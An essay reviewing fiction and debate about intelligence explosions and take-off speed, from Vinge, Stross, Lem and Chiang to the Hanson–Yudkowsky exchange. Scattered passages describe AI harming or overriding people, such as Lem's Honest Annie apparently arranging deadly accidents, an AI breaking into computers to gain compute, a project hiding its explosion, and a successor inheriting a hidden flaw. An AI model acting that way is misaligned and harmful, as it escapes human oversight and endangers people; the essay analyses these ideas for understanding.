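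In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the galaxy is divided into concentric Zones with different physical laws, and more advanced technology can work in the outer ones. At the start of the novel, a human expedition travels to the lower edge of the outermost Zone to explore an abandoned alien archive. The explorers know that old archives can be dangerous and believe they are being careful, but they restart a malign superintelligence, the Blight. It grows in their machines for days before killing nearly all the explorers.

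In an online discussion that Stross joined, readers disagreed about what makes the Blight possible. One argued that the algorithm is decisive, because an unstoppable superintelligence appears as soon as somebody runs it. Another pointed out that the program can run only because the archive lies so far out, where far more computation is physically possible. The story needs both the algorithm and the location. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that owns enough hardware for a superintelligence but lacks only the right program.

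The comparison has a serious weakness, however, because somebody had built the Blight long before the humans arrived. The days it spends growing in the opening are the time needed to unpack an existing superintelligence, so they are poor evidence about how quickly a roughly human-level AI could improve itself. The opening is a better model of what might follow if someone copied or stole a finished system and ran it without understanding it.

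The Zones also limit what superintelligences can do. Most of these "Powers" leave lesser minds alone, because the inner regions would be fatal to them, and they burn out or disappear within a few decades. The Blight, unusually, wants to reach inwards. Vinge invented these rules partly so he could still write about people. In his 1998 comments on the Singularity, he described the Zones as a playing field for trying out different possibilities.

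### A soft take-off that consumes the planets

In *Accelerando*, which Stross published as separate stories before making them into a novel in 2005, people hand more and more of their thinking to software over several decades, and many eventually move their minds into computers. No single event starts this take-off. At what the book calls "the moment of maximum change", about ten billion humans live in the solar system, each with a billion software agents working for them. Almost half of these humans were born before the year 2000. Machines have already taken Mercury apart and turned it into solar-powered computers, and they will do the same to Venus next.

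The supply of computing matter limits the change. The builders want to convert all the planets, moons and asteroids into processors, which would hold as many human-equivalent minds as a galaxy with ten billion people around every star. If the galaxy has 100 billion stars, that is 100 billion times the population around one star, or about 37 doublings. With one doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, this growth would take 73 years. If the machines could double their number every week, it would take less than nine months. The take-off therefore stays soft only as long as turning rock into computers is slow.

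A later passage describes shells of tiny computers around the sun. They contain barely a thousandth of the planets' mass, yet they could already support a billion civilisations as complex as the one before the planets were dismantled. If each kilogram kept computing at the same rate, using the other 99.9 per cent would double the total computing power only about ten more times. After that, further growth would have to come from better designs or from other stars. The fast minds in the book don't want to leave, because communication is quickest near the centre and any traveller would fall behind in an economy that changes so rapidly. Several readers in the discussion with Stross found it hard to believe that nobody would send out even one self-copying probe.

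The pace also depends on who is measuring it. The change takes decades by the calendar, but minds that run very fast experience it as far longer. The two billion or so mostly unmodified humans who remain on Earth can't follow what is happening and mistake the acceleration for a collapse.

In 2005 Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft take-off and found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. In *Accelerando*, a soft take-off still goes badly. Stross told readers that most of humanity is dead by chapter 8, that the human "survivors" at the end are simulations, and that the AI running them for its own reasons is not benevolent. People in the book have decades of visible warning but no effective way to use it, and they lose control because they are competing with minds that are better at nearly everything.

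### A future in which software stops improving

Vinge's *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) takes place thousands of years from now, and the take-off has never happened. Humans have settled other stars, but their computers still run programs built on layers of code thousands of years old. Specialists search these layers like archaeologists, because finding an old program is often easier than writing a new one. The novel shares its universe with *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and its characters live in the Slow Zone, where technical progress levels off within a few hundred years and people remember our time as an "era of failed dreams".

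The Zones are invented, but Vinge also proposed a cause that could operate in the real world. He called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". The greatest effectiveness a software system can have, he suggested, rises in direct proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware, meaning its speed, bandwidth and memory. As a formula:

*E = k × log₁₀ H*

Here *E* is the maximum effectiveness of the software, *H* is the power of the hardware, and *k* is a constant, which can be set to 1. If hardware starts at 1,000 units, effectiveness is 3. Three successive thousandfold gains in hardware work out as follows:

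| Hardware | Software effectiveness | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | |
| 1 million | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 3 |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 3 |

Hardware has become a billion times more powerful, but software has become only four times more effective. If hardware power doubles every two years, each thousandfold gain takes about 20 years, so effectiveness rises linearly over time.

But the rule alone doesn't prevent a take-off. Suppose better software also helps engineers improve hardware, so that they work twice as fast when effectiveness doubles. The first thousandfold gain still takes 20 years, but the second takes 10 and the third less than 7. The steps stay the same size but arrive faster and faster. The rule also applies only to the best possible software, so if today's programs fall far short of it, better algorithms could bring large gains without new hardware. To prevent a take-off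 permanently, something must also stop the hardware from improving.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how progress might stall before a Singularity. In his scenario, companies attempt ever larger software projects and fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop asking for more powerful chips because nobody can make good use of them. Manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even if no physical barrier is in sight. Materials research later stagnates too, partly because scientists no longer get better computers. This is a self-improvement loop in reverse, in which each setback slows progress in the next field.

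Vinge did not present the logarithmic rule as a true principle. He admitted that he had given no hint of how to measure the effectiveness of software, so the rule is open to the same problem as claims about exponential growth in intelligence. If each step of 3 multiplies the range of problems a program can solve by a thousand, then in the table, software keeps pace with hardware. Thorstad's examples from chess and weather prediction fit the rule well, but AI still became far more capable.

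In 1998 Vinge suggested a way to tell which future was coming. If programmers went on building large systems by deterministic engineering, he would bet on the logarithmic rule. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the Singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described in animal terms. By the early 2010s neural networks, which developers train instead of writing their behaviour line by line, were taking over speech and image recognition. Demand for advanced chips has also grown. By Vinge's own signs, the world has moved away from the future depicted in *A Deepness in the Sky*.

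### The worm and the rise of humans

Even if progress doesn't stall, a hard take-off isn't necessarily likely. Vinge gives his reasons for expecting one in *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He imagines a research group trying variations on its general theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. In a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes, he bases this partly on the Slammer worm and partly on the rise of humans among the animals.

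Slammer was a malicious program that infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in January 2003. It showed that a program can spread around the world before anyone can react. But it did not become more intelligent as it spread, so it is evidence about copying and doesn't help us estimate how long a take-off would last. Slammer was also under 400 bytes. A one-terabyte AI model would take more than two hours to cross a connection of one gigabit per second, and it would then need specialised chips at the other end. If enough suitable computers were open to a dangerous AI, Slammer would be a reasonable guide to what it might do after a take-off.

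The rise of humans is better evidence that a more intelligent kind of creature can change the world much faster than its predecessors could, but it doesn't suggest that the change would take only hours. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it had no farms or cities. Vinge imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than its keepers. At that rate, 300,000 years of thought would take about 110 days, and the 10,000 years since agriculture began would take less than four days. The machine would need longer if it had to wait for experiments, deliveries or people.

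Speed may also be the wrong thing to compare. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking at high speed. Humans differ from other animals in the strong sense, whereas faster chips alone produce only the weak kind of superhumanity. The analogy therefore shows how much a better kind of mind could matter, but not how to get from a fast mind to a better one.

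### What the critics said

Robin Hanson wanted these claims examined more closely, so he invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to comment on them in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, but not Good. Vinge replied to the comments, and everyone then moved to an open debate by email.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, replied that a simple "resistive term" can turn any singularity into something finite. He argued that nothing works perfectly, and that power failures, breakdowns and hostile neighbours would interrupt anyone who tried to race ahead. He is right about the mathematics, but it may offer little protection, because resistance has to be strong from the start to make a take-off slow. Suppose a system's ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. It would reach infinity after exactly one year. If resistance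 subtracts a thousandth of the cube of ability from that rate, growth levels off at 1,000 instead, but ability passes 900 after about a year, only three days later than it would have without resistance.

Vinge answered that he had never claimed anything would become infinite, and that some apparent barriers might be misconceptions. His one real disagreement was with Benford's view that those who race ahead would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge thought they would soon have their own infrastructure. This is easy in the stories, where Bear's cells can use any living body and the machines in *Accelerando* can use a planet. A real AI would at first depend on data centres, power stations and chip factories that people run, so Benford's objection is strongest early in a take-off and weakens as machines take over that work.

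The philosopher Max More found human-level AI plausible but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly. He argued that even very fast thinkers would have to wait for experiments and work with slower organisations, so he expected progress to surge over years or decades. Vinge replied that most people he met found human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. On speed, he referred More back to his argument about faster simulation. He also said that a soft take-off would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

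In his follow-up post, *Singularity*, Hanson complained that Vinge was squeezing into a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion, and that admitting a slower transition was possible was not an analysis. He also objected to the idea that progress speeds up as processors do. Progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years, he argued, while human brains ran at the same speed, and its rate hardly changed when computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century.

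Finney (1998) suggested that there might be a threshold. He argued that computers still supplied only a tiny share of the world's total thinking power, so even a huge increase in their speed would have little noticeable effect until that share became large. Hanson answered that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, output would double only about every two years, which might be too slow for Vinge's scenario. This is a good reply if computers keep improving at the old pace, but it doesn't cover the case Vinge had in mind, in which the computers themselves shorten the doubling time.

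Damien Sullivan, another of the commenters, argued that large companies were already superhuman intelligences. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a company can design one. Companies have grown more capable for centuries without setting off an explosion, which is some evidence that superhuman ability alone is not enough to cause one. But a company can't copy its best engineers overnight or run them at a thousand times normal speed, and software might be able to do both.

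During the email debate, Vinge ranked the outcomes he thought most likely, though he called it foolish to bet. He put a very hard take-off first, arising from huge numbers of small networked devices, and no Singularity at all second, because people never learn to manage complex software. He ranked the more gradual routes, in which people and their networks become more intelligent together, below both. He had put the two extremes into his novels or soon would.

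By 2010 Vinge had come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be closer to what was happening than the rise of humans. That explosion took millions of years, but he thought the coming era might bring as much variety and change in decades. The comparison suggests that many new kinds of mind would develop side by side, unless the first to arrive prevented the others from emerging. Vinge left open whether that would happen.

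## Minds that redesign themselves in Lem and Chiang

Vinge distinguished a faster mind from a better kind of mind, but he didn't describe how a mind could turn itself into a better kind. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had already tried to describe this in *Imaginary Magnitude*. Part of the book is about Golem XIV, a supercomputer that the American military builds to plan its wars. Golem refuses the work, moves to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and lectures there. In one lecture, "About Itself", it explains how it raised its own intelligence and why it has stopped for now.

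Golem puts the human brain at zero on a scale of intelligence and asks the audience to imagine it growing like a balloon and climbing through an IQ of 200, 300 and 400 until it disappears into a layer of cloud, which Golem calls a "zone of silence". Inside the zone, the brain can no longer work as it used to and can't yet work in the new way. If it comes out at the top, it differs from its old self as much as people differ from monkeys. More zones lie above, and Golem doesn't know how many. A mind between two zones can keep learning forever, but only in its own way, so people could add to human knowledge without limit and never reach Golem's level.

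Evolution can't cross a zone, because an animal whose brain stops working dies. Golem crossed the first one by dividing itself in two, so that one part could rebuild the other. It also set up a rescue program to revive itself if the crossing failed. It later realised the program couldn't have worked, because some of the changes are irreversible, and it admits it had "more luck than sense".

Speed alone doesn't raise a mind to a higher level of intelligence. According to the book's advice to people attending the lectures, extracted on lem.pl's *Lem at Amazon*, Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a human, yet it stands only one level above its audience.

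### Why Golem can't plan its next step

Golem argues that a mind can describe itself only as well as its present level allows, but needs richer means than it has to design the next level. It compares this to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate is carrying. A mind that somehow gets in has the means it lacked before, but the next club charges still more. The mind cannot work out in advance, from any theory, whether a zone is "a trap or a tunnel".

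If Golem is right, I. J. Good's argument fails at the step where each machine designs a better one, because a better mind can come about only through a gamble. Golem appeals to Gödel's theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But this is a limit on proof, and engineers can build and test a new design without proving that it is better. The theorem is therefore no evidence that real AI development has such barriers.

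Lem had described a way round the problem in *Summa Technologiae*, his 1964 work of non-fiction. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, quotes Lem's suggestion of treating an intelligence amplifier as a "black box", whose makers care about the results and know nothing of its inner workings. Evolution produced the human brain in this way, with no understanding involved. Even in the story, Golem comes from a kind of machine evolution. So Lem thought that a mind could produce something more intelligent than itself by trial and error, though it couldn't foresee the result.

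### If the path upward is broken

If a mind has an even chance of surviving each zone, its chance of getting through ten in a row is 1 in 1,024. But if it can save a copy of itself before each attempt, it loses only the time spent when it fails, and it needs about two attempts per zone, or twenty in all. At one attempt a month, that takes less than two years. Golem can't do this because its mind is bound up with its hardware, but AI developers routinely save copies of their models, so a failed attempt could delay a software mind rather than destroy it.

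Even if such a climb took decades, people watching it would see long standstills and sudden jumps. Each jump would be a discontinuity, and the earlier trend would be little help in predicting what came after it.

Saved copies also help only if somebody can recognise success. An earlier machine, Golem XIII, went deep into the first zone, rose higher than its successor and got stuck there. Its engineers blamed its strange behaviour on a "schizophrenic defect". A mind may also cross one zone in a form that can't cross the next. Golem compares such minds to insects, which evolved external skeletons and have since produced a huge number of species without escaping that design. A developer who discovered this three levels up would have to go back to an old copy and start again.

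Another risk is that a mind's attitudes may change along with its abilities. One level above Golem is the machine Honest Annie, which has almost nothing to say to people. When terrorists plot to blow up both machines, a series of accidents stops them. Their truck's brakes jam, two of them fall ill, and their dynamite explodes and kills four. The narrator suspects Annie caused the accidents, and thinks she gave the plotters no more thought than a person gives flies. Golem treats people more considerately, but if it can't describe the mind it would become, it can't check whether that mind would do the same.

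Golem also regards personality as a defect that takes up part of a mind's powers. In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can exist without a personality, but he rejects Golem's view that human emotion is redundant. A machine that redesigned itself purely to think better might remove the traits people were relying on.

Golem says it is putting off its next step partly because each route upward closes off the others. Hours after the lecture, Golem and Annie both fall silent for good. The only trace is in the electricity records. Golem drew 90 per cent of its permitted power for nine minutes, and then both machines stopped drawing any. The narrator never finds out whether they rose to a higher level or destroyed themselves.

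### A man who can see himself think

Self-knowledge comes more easily in Ted Chiang's story "Understand", which first appeared in *Asimov's Science Fiction* in August 1991, according to MDWiki's *Understand (story)*. Leon Greco suffers brain damage after nearly drowning, and doctors give him hormone K, an experimental drug that regrows neurons. Each dose also makes him more intelligent. After giving himself a fourth dose, he reports, "I see myself thinking, and I see the equations that describe my thinking." He can then rework his own habits of thought.

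This takes him a long way, but *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* explains that Greco discovers a human brain can't sustain the fully self-knowing mind he wants. He plans to release technical breakthroughs so that the rest of the world will develop the technology he needs. In AI terms, his software intelligence explosion has reached the limits of fixed hardware. His largest gains also came from a drug that other people had made, and his self-knowledge mostly helped him make better use of those gains.

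Another patient, Reynolds, has had the same treatment and wants to use his intelligence to improve the world, while Greco cares only about knowledge. Greco's power to rewrite himself has made him easier to attack. Reynolds plants clues and then kills him by saying the word "understand", which makes Greco's mind assemble them into a thought that destroys it.

Greco gains access to his own mind and an understanding of it at the same time, whereas AI developers can read and change every number in a neural network without knowing what most of those numbers do. An AI with access to its own files would start from the same position as the developers. It could make changes and measure the results long before it could follow its own thinking as Greco does.

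### Minds that take twenty years to raise

Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) is about digital creatures called digients, which people bring up almost like children. The digients play, talk and sometimes explore the physical world in a robot body. Ana, one of their carers, concludes that "experience is algorithmically incompressible", a line the philosopher Catherine Stinson quotes in *Raising an AI Teenager*. Ana thinks that if common sense comes from twenty years in the world, anyone who wants to create it must spend twenty years doing so.

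If every new generation of AI needed such an upbringing, a hard take-off would be impossible. Chalmers's 49 generations of 10 per cent improvement would take 980 years. But each generation would need the full upbringing only if nothing carried over from the last. Human children have to start again because nobody can copy an adult's memory into them. Once developers have raised one capable AI, they can copy it in hours, and its successor can learn from its output.

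Language models have also shown that an AI can absorb a great deal of recorded experience quickly. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. Developers train models on more text than that in months, because thousands of chips can work on it at once. This is strong evidence against Ana's rule as a general law. The rule holds up better for knowledge that nobody has written down, or that depends on waiting for something to happen, such as how a drug affects patients after ten years.

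Stinson uses the novella to criticise the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which she regards as a slippery slope. She argues that the chain reaction would continue only if social and practical skills improved along with programming at every stage, and she sees no reason why they should. She also doubted that chatbots could have original thoughts or that more data and faster processors would produce general intelligence. The first doubt is out of date, since AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. Her point about uneven skills is harder to dismiss, but a self-improvement loop requires only the skills used in AI research, and a system could excel at those while remaining a poor diplomat or miner.

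Her other objection is that AI depends on things it doesn't control. In the novella, the digients' virtual world loses its users, and the digients can't run on the platform that replaces it. Yaziji (2024), in *The Moth and the Bat*, blames their obsolescence on the logic of digital capitalism. However clever the digients are, they need people to pay for converting their software to the new platform. This fits Benford's view that anyone who advances faster than others still depends on them.

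### The 2021 essay

Chiang argued directly against the idea of an intelligence explosion in "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter", a March 2021 essay for the *New Yorker*. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes Chiang's conclusion that the idea becomes less plausible "the more we scrutinize" its assumptions.

The essay begins by comparing Good's argument to the proof of God's existence by Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can imagine. He reasoned that a God who exists is greater than one who doesn't, so God must exist. Chiang thinks Good similarly tries to argue a being into existence, by defining an ultraintelligent machine and deducing what it would do. The comparison fits Good's confidence that an explosion would follow once such a machine was built, but it isn't quite fair,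 because he forecast separately that somebody would build one.

Chiang next asks how one person could raise another's intelligence. Plenty of people have an IQ of 130, yet none of them knows how to raise somebody else's from 70 to 100, which ought to be the easier part. Perhaps doing so takes an IQ of 300. Even that person might be able to raise others only to 200, which would be a wonderful achievement but would not start an intelligence explosion. That would require working out how to turn an IQ of 300 into 350.

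The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, objects to the size of that step. Going from 300 to 301 sounds much easier, and fifty such steps reach 350. Smaller steps make the climb easier to imagine, but they don't show that it would continue, because the gains could shrink, as they do in the halving example. cowtrix also points out that AI researchers don't measure intelligence with a single number, and Chiang uses IQ only for convenience. IQ ranks people against one another, and fewer than one person in ten billion would score 200, so a score of 300 has no clear meaning.

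A better reply is that people can redesign AI in a way they can't redesign each other's brains. Chiang wanted to see successes at the easy end, and AI developers have produced them year after year by making systems much more capable than the ones before. This seriously weakens his analogy with human intelligence, but leaves open how far the improvements can go once the systems are better than their makers.

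### Are there any intelligence knobs?

Some defenders of the explosion say that a system can become more intelligent without anyone fully understanding it. Chiang replies that they are assuming hidden "intelligence knobs" exist, which he sees little reason to believe. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of a roundworm and still can't fully explain its behaviour, and a human brain has about 86 billion. He also cites a remark credited to the engineer Emerson Pugh, that if the brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The writer Jetse de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, answers that a civilisation may collectively understand things that no single brain can.

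Full understanding has turned out to be unnecessary for AI. Training a neural network means measuring its errors and automatically adjusting billions of numbers to reduce them, much as Lem expected of his black box. cowtrix names compute as the main knob, and says decades of research have repeatedly shown that clever human designs can't compete with using more of it. Progress since 2021 has largely supported this, so Chiang's doubt about knobs is the part of his essay that has held up least well.

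However, an AI may not be able to use every method that people can use to improve it. Adding compute requires more chips and power, which take time and money. If this were the only method, each round of improvement would have to wait for new hardware. An intelligence explosion through software alone needs new ideas.

Chiang doubts that extra speed would lead an AI to research breakthroughs. He imagines an AI as capable as an average programmer, running a hundred times faster for a year. This is like locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task, and he thinks that such a person might never make a breakthrough. He may be right about this case, but it assumes that the AI is only average. A developer could instead copy the AI that was best at research and run many copies that shared their results.

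He also compares self-improvement to a compiler translating its own code. A compiler is a program that turns human-written code into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces very fast programs, but translates it with a crude older one, so the new compiler itself runs slowly. If the new compiler then translates its own code, the resulting version runs fast too. Doing this again produces the same program, so the improvement stops after one round. The compiler uses the same methods as before, only faster. An AI that only made its own code more efficient would stop in a similar way, whereas one that could do original research might not.

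cowtrix likes the comparison for another reason. A compiler can contain a malicious feature that it inserts into every new copy of itself, even though nothing in the human-written code reveals it. An AI that helped to build its successors could pass on a hidden flaw in the same way, and testing each new system for ability alone wouldn't find it.

Chiang's last technical doubt is about how far programmers can optimise software for every situation, including new ones, as they can for a known task. He allows for some improvement but says that an explosion would require it to be almost unlimited. cowtrix replies that the limit may be orders of magnitude above human intelligence, since nothing makes the human level special. Models trained mainly to predict text have since become useful for programming, mathematics and many other tasks, which shows that generality can emerge without a programmer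 planning for each case.

### Self-improvement as something civilisations do

Chiang does accept one kind of recursive self-improvement, in which inventions help later people to make further inventions. People born ten thousand years ago were probably as intelligent as people today, but they had no written numbers, calculus or computers. Inventing calculus didn't make Newton more intelligent, and it benefited the rest of humanity more than it benefited him. On this view, neither a lone genius nor a lone AI could set off an intelligence explosion.

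De Vries agrees with most of this but thinks Chiang is arguing against a kind of machine that nobody is building. AI systems learn from data that millions of people produce, and researchers improve them together, so AI is already part of the civilisation that improves itself. In 2021 he could point to search engines and translation software. The case is stronger now that AI writes most of the code at leading AI companies.

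Chiang also considers whether many AI systems working together might form something like a civilisation of their own, and thinks it might take about as many of them as there are people. Only one person in several thousand gets a doctorate in physics, so developers might have to create thousands of human-equivalent AIs to get one physicist, and perhaps eight billion to match all of humanity's innovation. But humanity needs a large population partly because it can't copy its physicists. If one person in 4,000 could become a physicist, eight billion people would supply two million. A developer with one AI physicist could make two million copies of it instead of creating eight billion AIs, though the copies would share its blind spots.

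Besides researchers, a civilisation has laboratories, factories and customers, and its discoveries often come from people trying to solve problems that no research department has thought of. Copies of a company's AI could exchange results far faster than human scientists do, which might compress centuries of purely intellectual progress. But they would still have to get chips, electricity and much of their evidence about the world from outside. The company's potential lead over everyone else therefore depends on how much of a civilisation's work it can do inside its own data centres.

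## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on a single runaway project

In November and December 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about whether one AI project could overtake the rest of the world mostly through its own work. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, enormous rise in an AI's ability. Yudkowsky expected it to take weeks or hours and to happen inside a single system. Hanson doubted both claims, but he called the second, locality, "the real sticking point".

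Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools never seemed to make the team radically productive, even at improving those tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

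Yudkowsky replied that a mouse helps with only a small part of designing computers. He wrote that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

### Optimization that acts on itself

Yudkowsky uses "optimization" to mean hitting a small target in a huge space of possibilities. Almost every random arrangement of a car's parts is useless for travel, so a process that reliably produces working cars is doing a lot of optimization. Natural selection and human thought both optimize, and both have changed far less than the things they design. Evolution produced cats while mutation and selection stayed mostly the same, apart from rare changes such as the invention of sex. Similarly, people developed farming and later physics with roughly the same brains.

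An AI that could rewrite its own code would break this pattern. Suppose programmers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary programming task, but if the AI itself uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and do every later task better, including the next improvement.

Yudkowsky compared an AI improving its own design to an investor reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year brings in $30 over three years if the owner spends the money. If she buys more bonds instead, her wealth grows exponentially, and *y = m × t* becomes *dy/dt = m × y*. Human knowledge was already growing roughly exponentially with unchanged brains, so he expected a self-improving AI to grow faster than that. If it was too weak to make useful changes to itself, he expected it to stall. He argued that a steady rise in between would need exactly the right law of diminishing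 returns, which he called an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

Gradual progress is possible under a wider range of conditions than Yudkowsky suggested. If an AI's yearly improvement equals the square root of its ability, its ability goes from 1 to 36 in ten years and to 121 in twenty, which is neither a standstill nor an explosion. Many other laws of diminishing returns give similar results. Hanson objected on empirical grounds that in real economies dozens of factors speed one another up, and the usual result is exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can write an equation that goes to infinity.

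Yudkowsky didn't rely on recursion alone. He gave several reasons why steady effort can have sudden results:

- Cascades, in which one advance opens the way to others. Farming produced surpluses, which supported cities, specialists and writing.
- Cycles, in which a process feeds itself. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each fission led on average to 1.0006 more, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have levelled off.
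- Insight, which makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics.
- Recursion, in which the AI improves the very methods it thinks with.

He added "magic", his name for methods that a more intelligent mind would find and people can't foresee.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for making rules. It won a war-game championship without having played a human before, but it lacked insight, and its improvements soon ran out. Yudkowsky therefore expected the fastest part of a take-off to begin when an AI could do AI theory about as well as its makers.

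An AI that improves itself slowly might also speed up suddenly by renting more computers or breaking into them. Yudkowsky supposed that ten thousand times as much computing power might make an AI only ten times faster at improving itself, which would still cut fifty years of work to five.

### From chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky's main historical evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and people. The two species share about 95 per cent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet four chimpanzees can't replace one human. Evolution changed these brains at a roughly constant pace and without foresight, and successive steps did not each take ten times as long as the one before. He inferred that better brain designs keep producing gains in ability at least up to the human level, and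 he saw nothing special about that level that would end the gains.

He also saw a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, but called it only a light suggestion. Many small changes might have added up, or people's motives might have changed, with more curious individuals making better use of the brainpower they already had. If motives were the cause, an AI wouldn't necessarily jump at the same point.

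Hanson had another explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Early humans could not pass their useful genes to chimpanzees, so those genes could spread only as humans themselves spread. Among people, ideas also travel by imitation and conversation, which has limited how far any group can get ahead. The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that modest changes in design can matter enormously, but it supports the prediction of a single runaway project only if AI projects are as isolated from one another as species are.

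### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned the dispute into a research problem by asking how much ability an AI gains when it uses its thinking to get more hardware, faster hardware or better algorithms for itself. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and compared it to *k*, the number of new fissions that each fission causes in a reactor.

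If *k* is below 1, progress fizzles. Suppose an AI that invests an amount of thought *w* gains only the base-10 logarithm of *w*. Investing 1,000 gains it 3, and investing those 3 as well raises the gain only to 3.001. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. Yudkowsky roughly attributed this view to Hanson, but he himself thought *k* might be far above 1.

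The speed also depends on delays. In the 1942 reactor, about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the further decay of fission products. Without them *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so the late neutrons limited how fast it could grow. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. In AI, better code and rented computers correspond to the immediate neutrons, and new chip factories to the late ones.

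To estimate *k*, researchers would need to know how ability rises with the size of a mind, its speed, the number of minds working together and the effort put into designing them. The available evidence, from human evolution, Moore's law and computer chess, is indirect, and people interpret it differently. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write its assumptions as curves and specify which historical observations would refute them. Later researchers partly took up this task with growth models. He thought people probably couldn't work out when an explosion would happen.

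### Growth modes and accumulated content

Hanson started from the history of the whole economy, which he divides into long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. By his estimates, output doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. If the next change is similar in size, the doubling time will fall to between three weeks and three months. In 2008 he thought such a change might come within a century and take several years.

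Hanson expected many people to share in this extraordinary speed-up, as they had in the previous two, farming and industry. Information about both leaked, so the pioneers had much smaller leads than humans had over other animals. He listed more than a dozen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when success depends on a few crucial design choices or when winners can seize resources first. They shrink when firms copy one another, follow common standards or need one another's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added another factor, how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its own work.

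Whether a single project could run away from the rest depends largely on what makes a mind capable. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces it accumulates. He suspected that content matters more, so he admired Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people entered common-sense facts by hand. If developers share architectures and content, the whole AI sector can grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless, because a stored sentence about Paris is useless to a system that lacks the machinery to understand it.

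In a 2010 post that the book includes, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people there are organised. Yet nobody fears that a genius will discover the theory of cities and build one that takes over the world, he argued, because cities work well by getting lots of details right. The comparison is weaker for software, because a developer can copy a program, change it and test it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a city.

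Hanson also guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportance to world domination. That is about 66 doublings, or one every two and a half hours if it happened in a week. Twenty insights that each doubled the AI's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of development before a critical point. After that, he argued, a further gain of two to six orders of magnitude, or roughly 7 to 20 doublings, would let the AI develop molecular manufacturing, and the rest would follow.

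Yudkowsky also said his argument would hold even if the explosion took two years. Hanson pointed out that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret that long, so a slower explosion makes his case depend more on secrecy.

### Emulated brains

Hanson worked out his view in most detail for emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains. In his scenario, dozens of groups try to build one once less than a billion dollars would buy a 1 per cent chance of success. The first success attracts huge investment to its rivals, so the leader is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. The leader then sells emulated workers, because the revenue is hard to resist even if sales reveal some of its secrets. The winner might make trillions of dollars, and its country might become as dominant as Britain once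 was, but nobody takes over the world.

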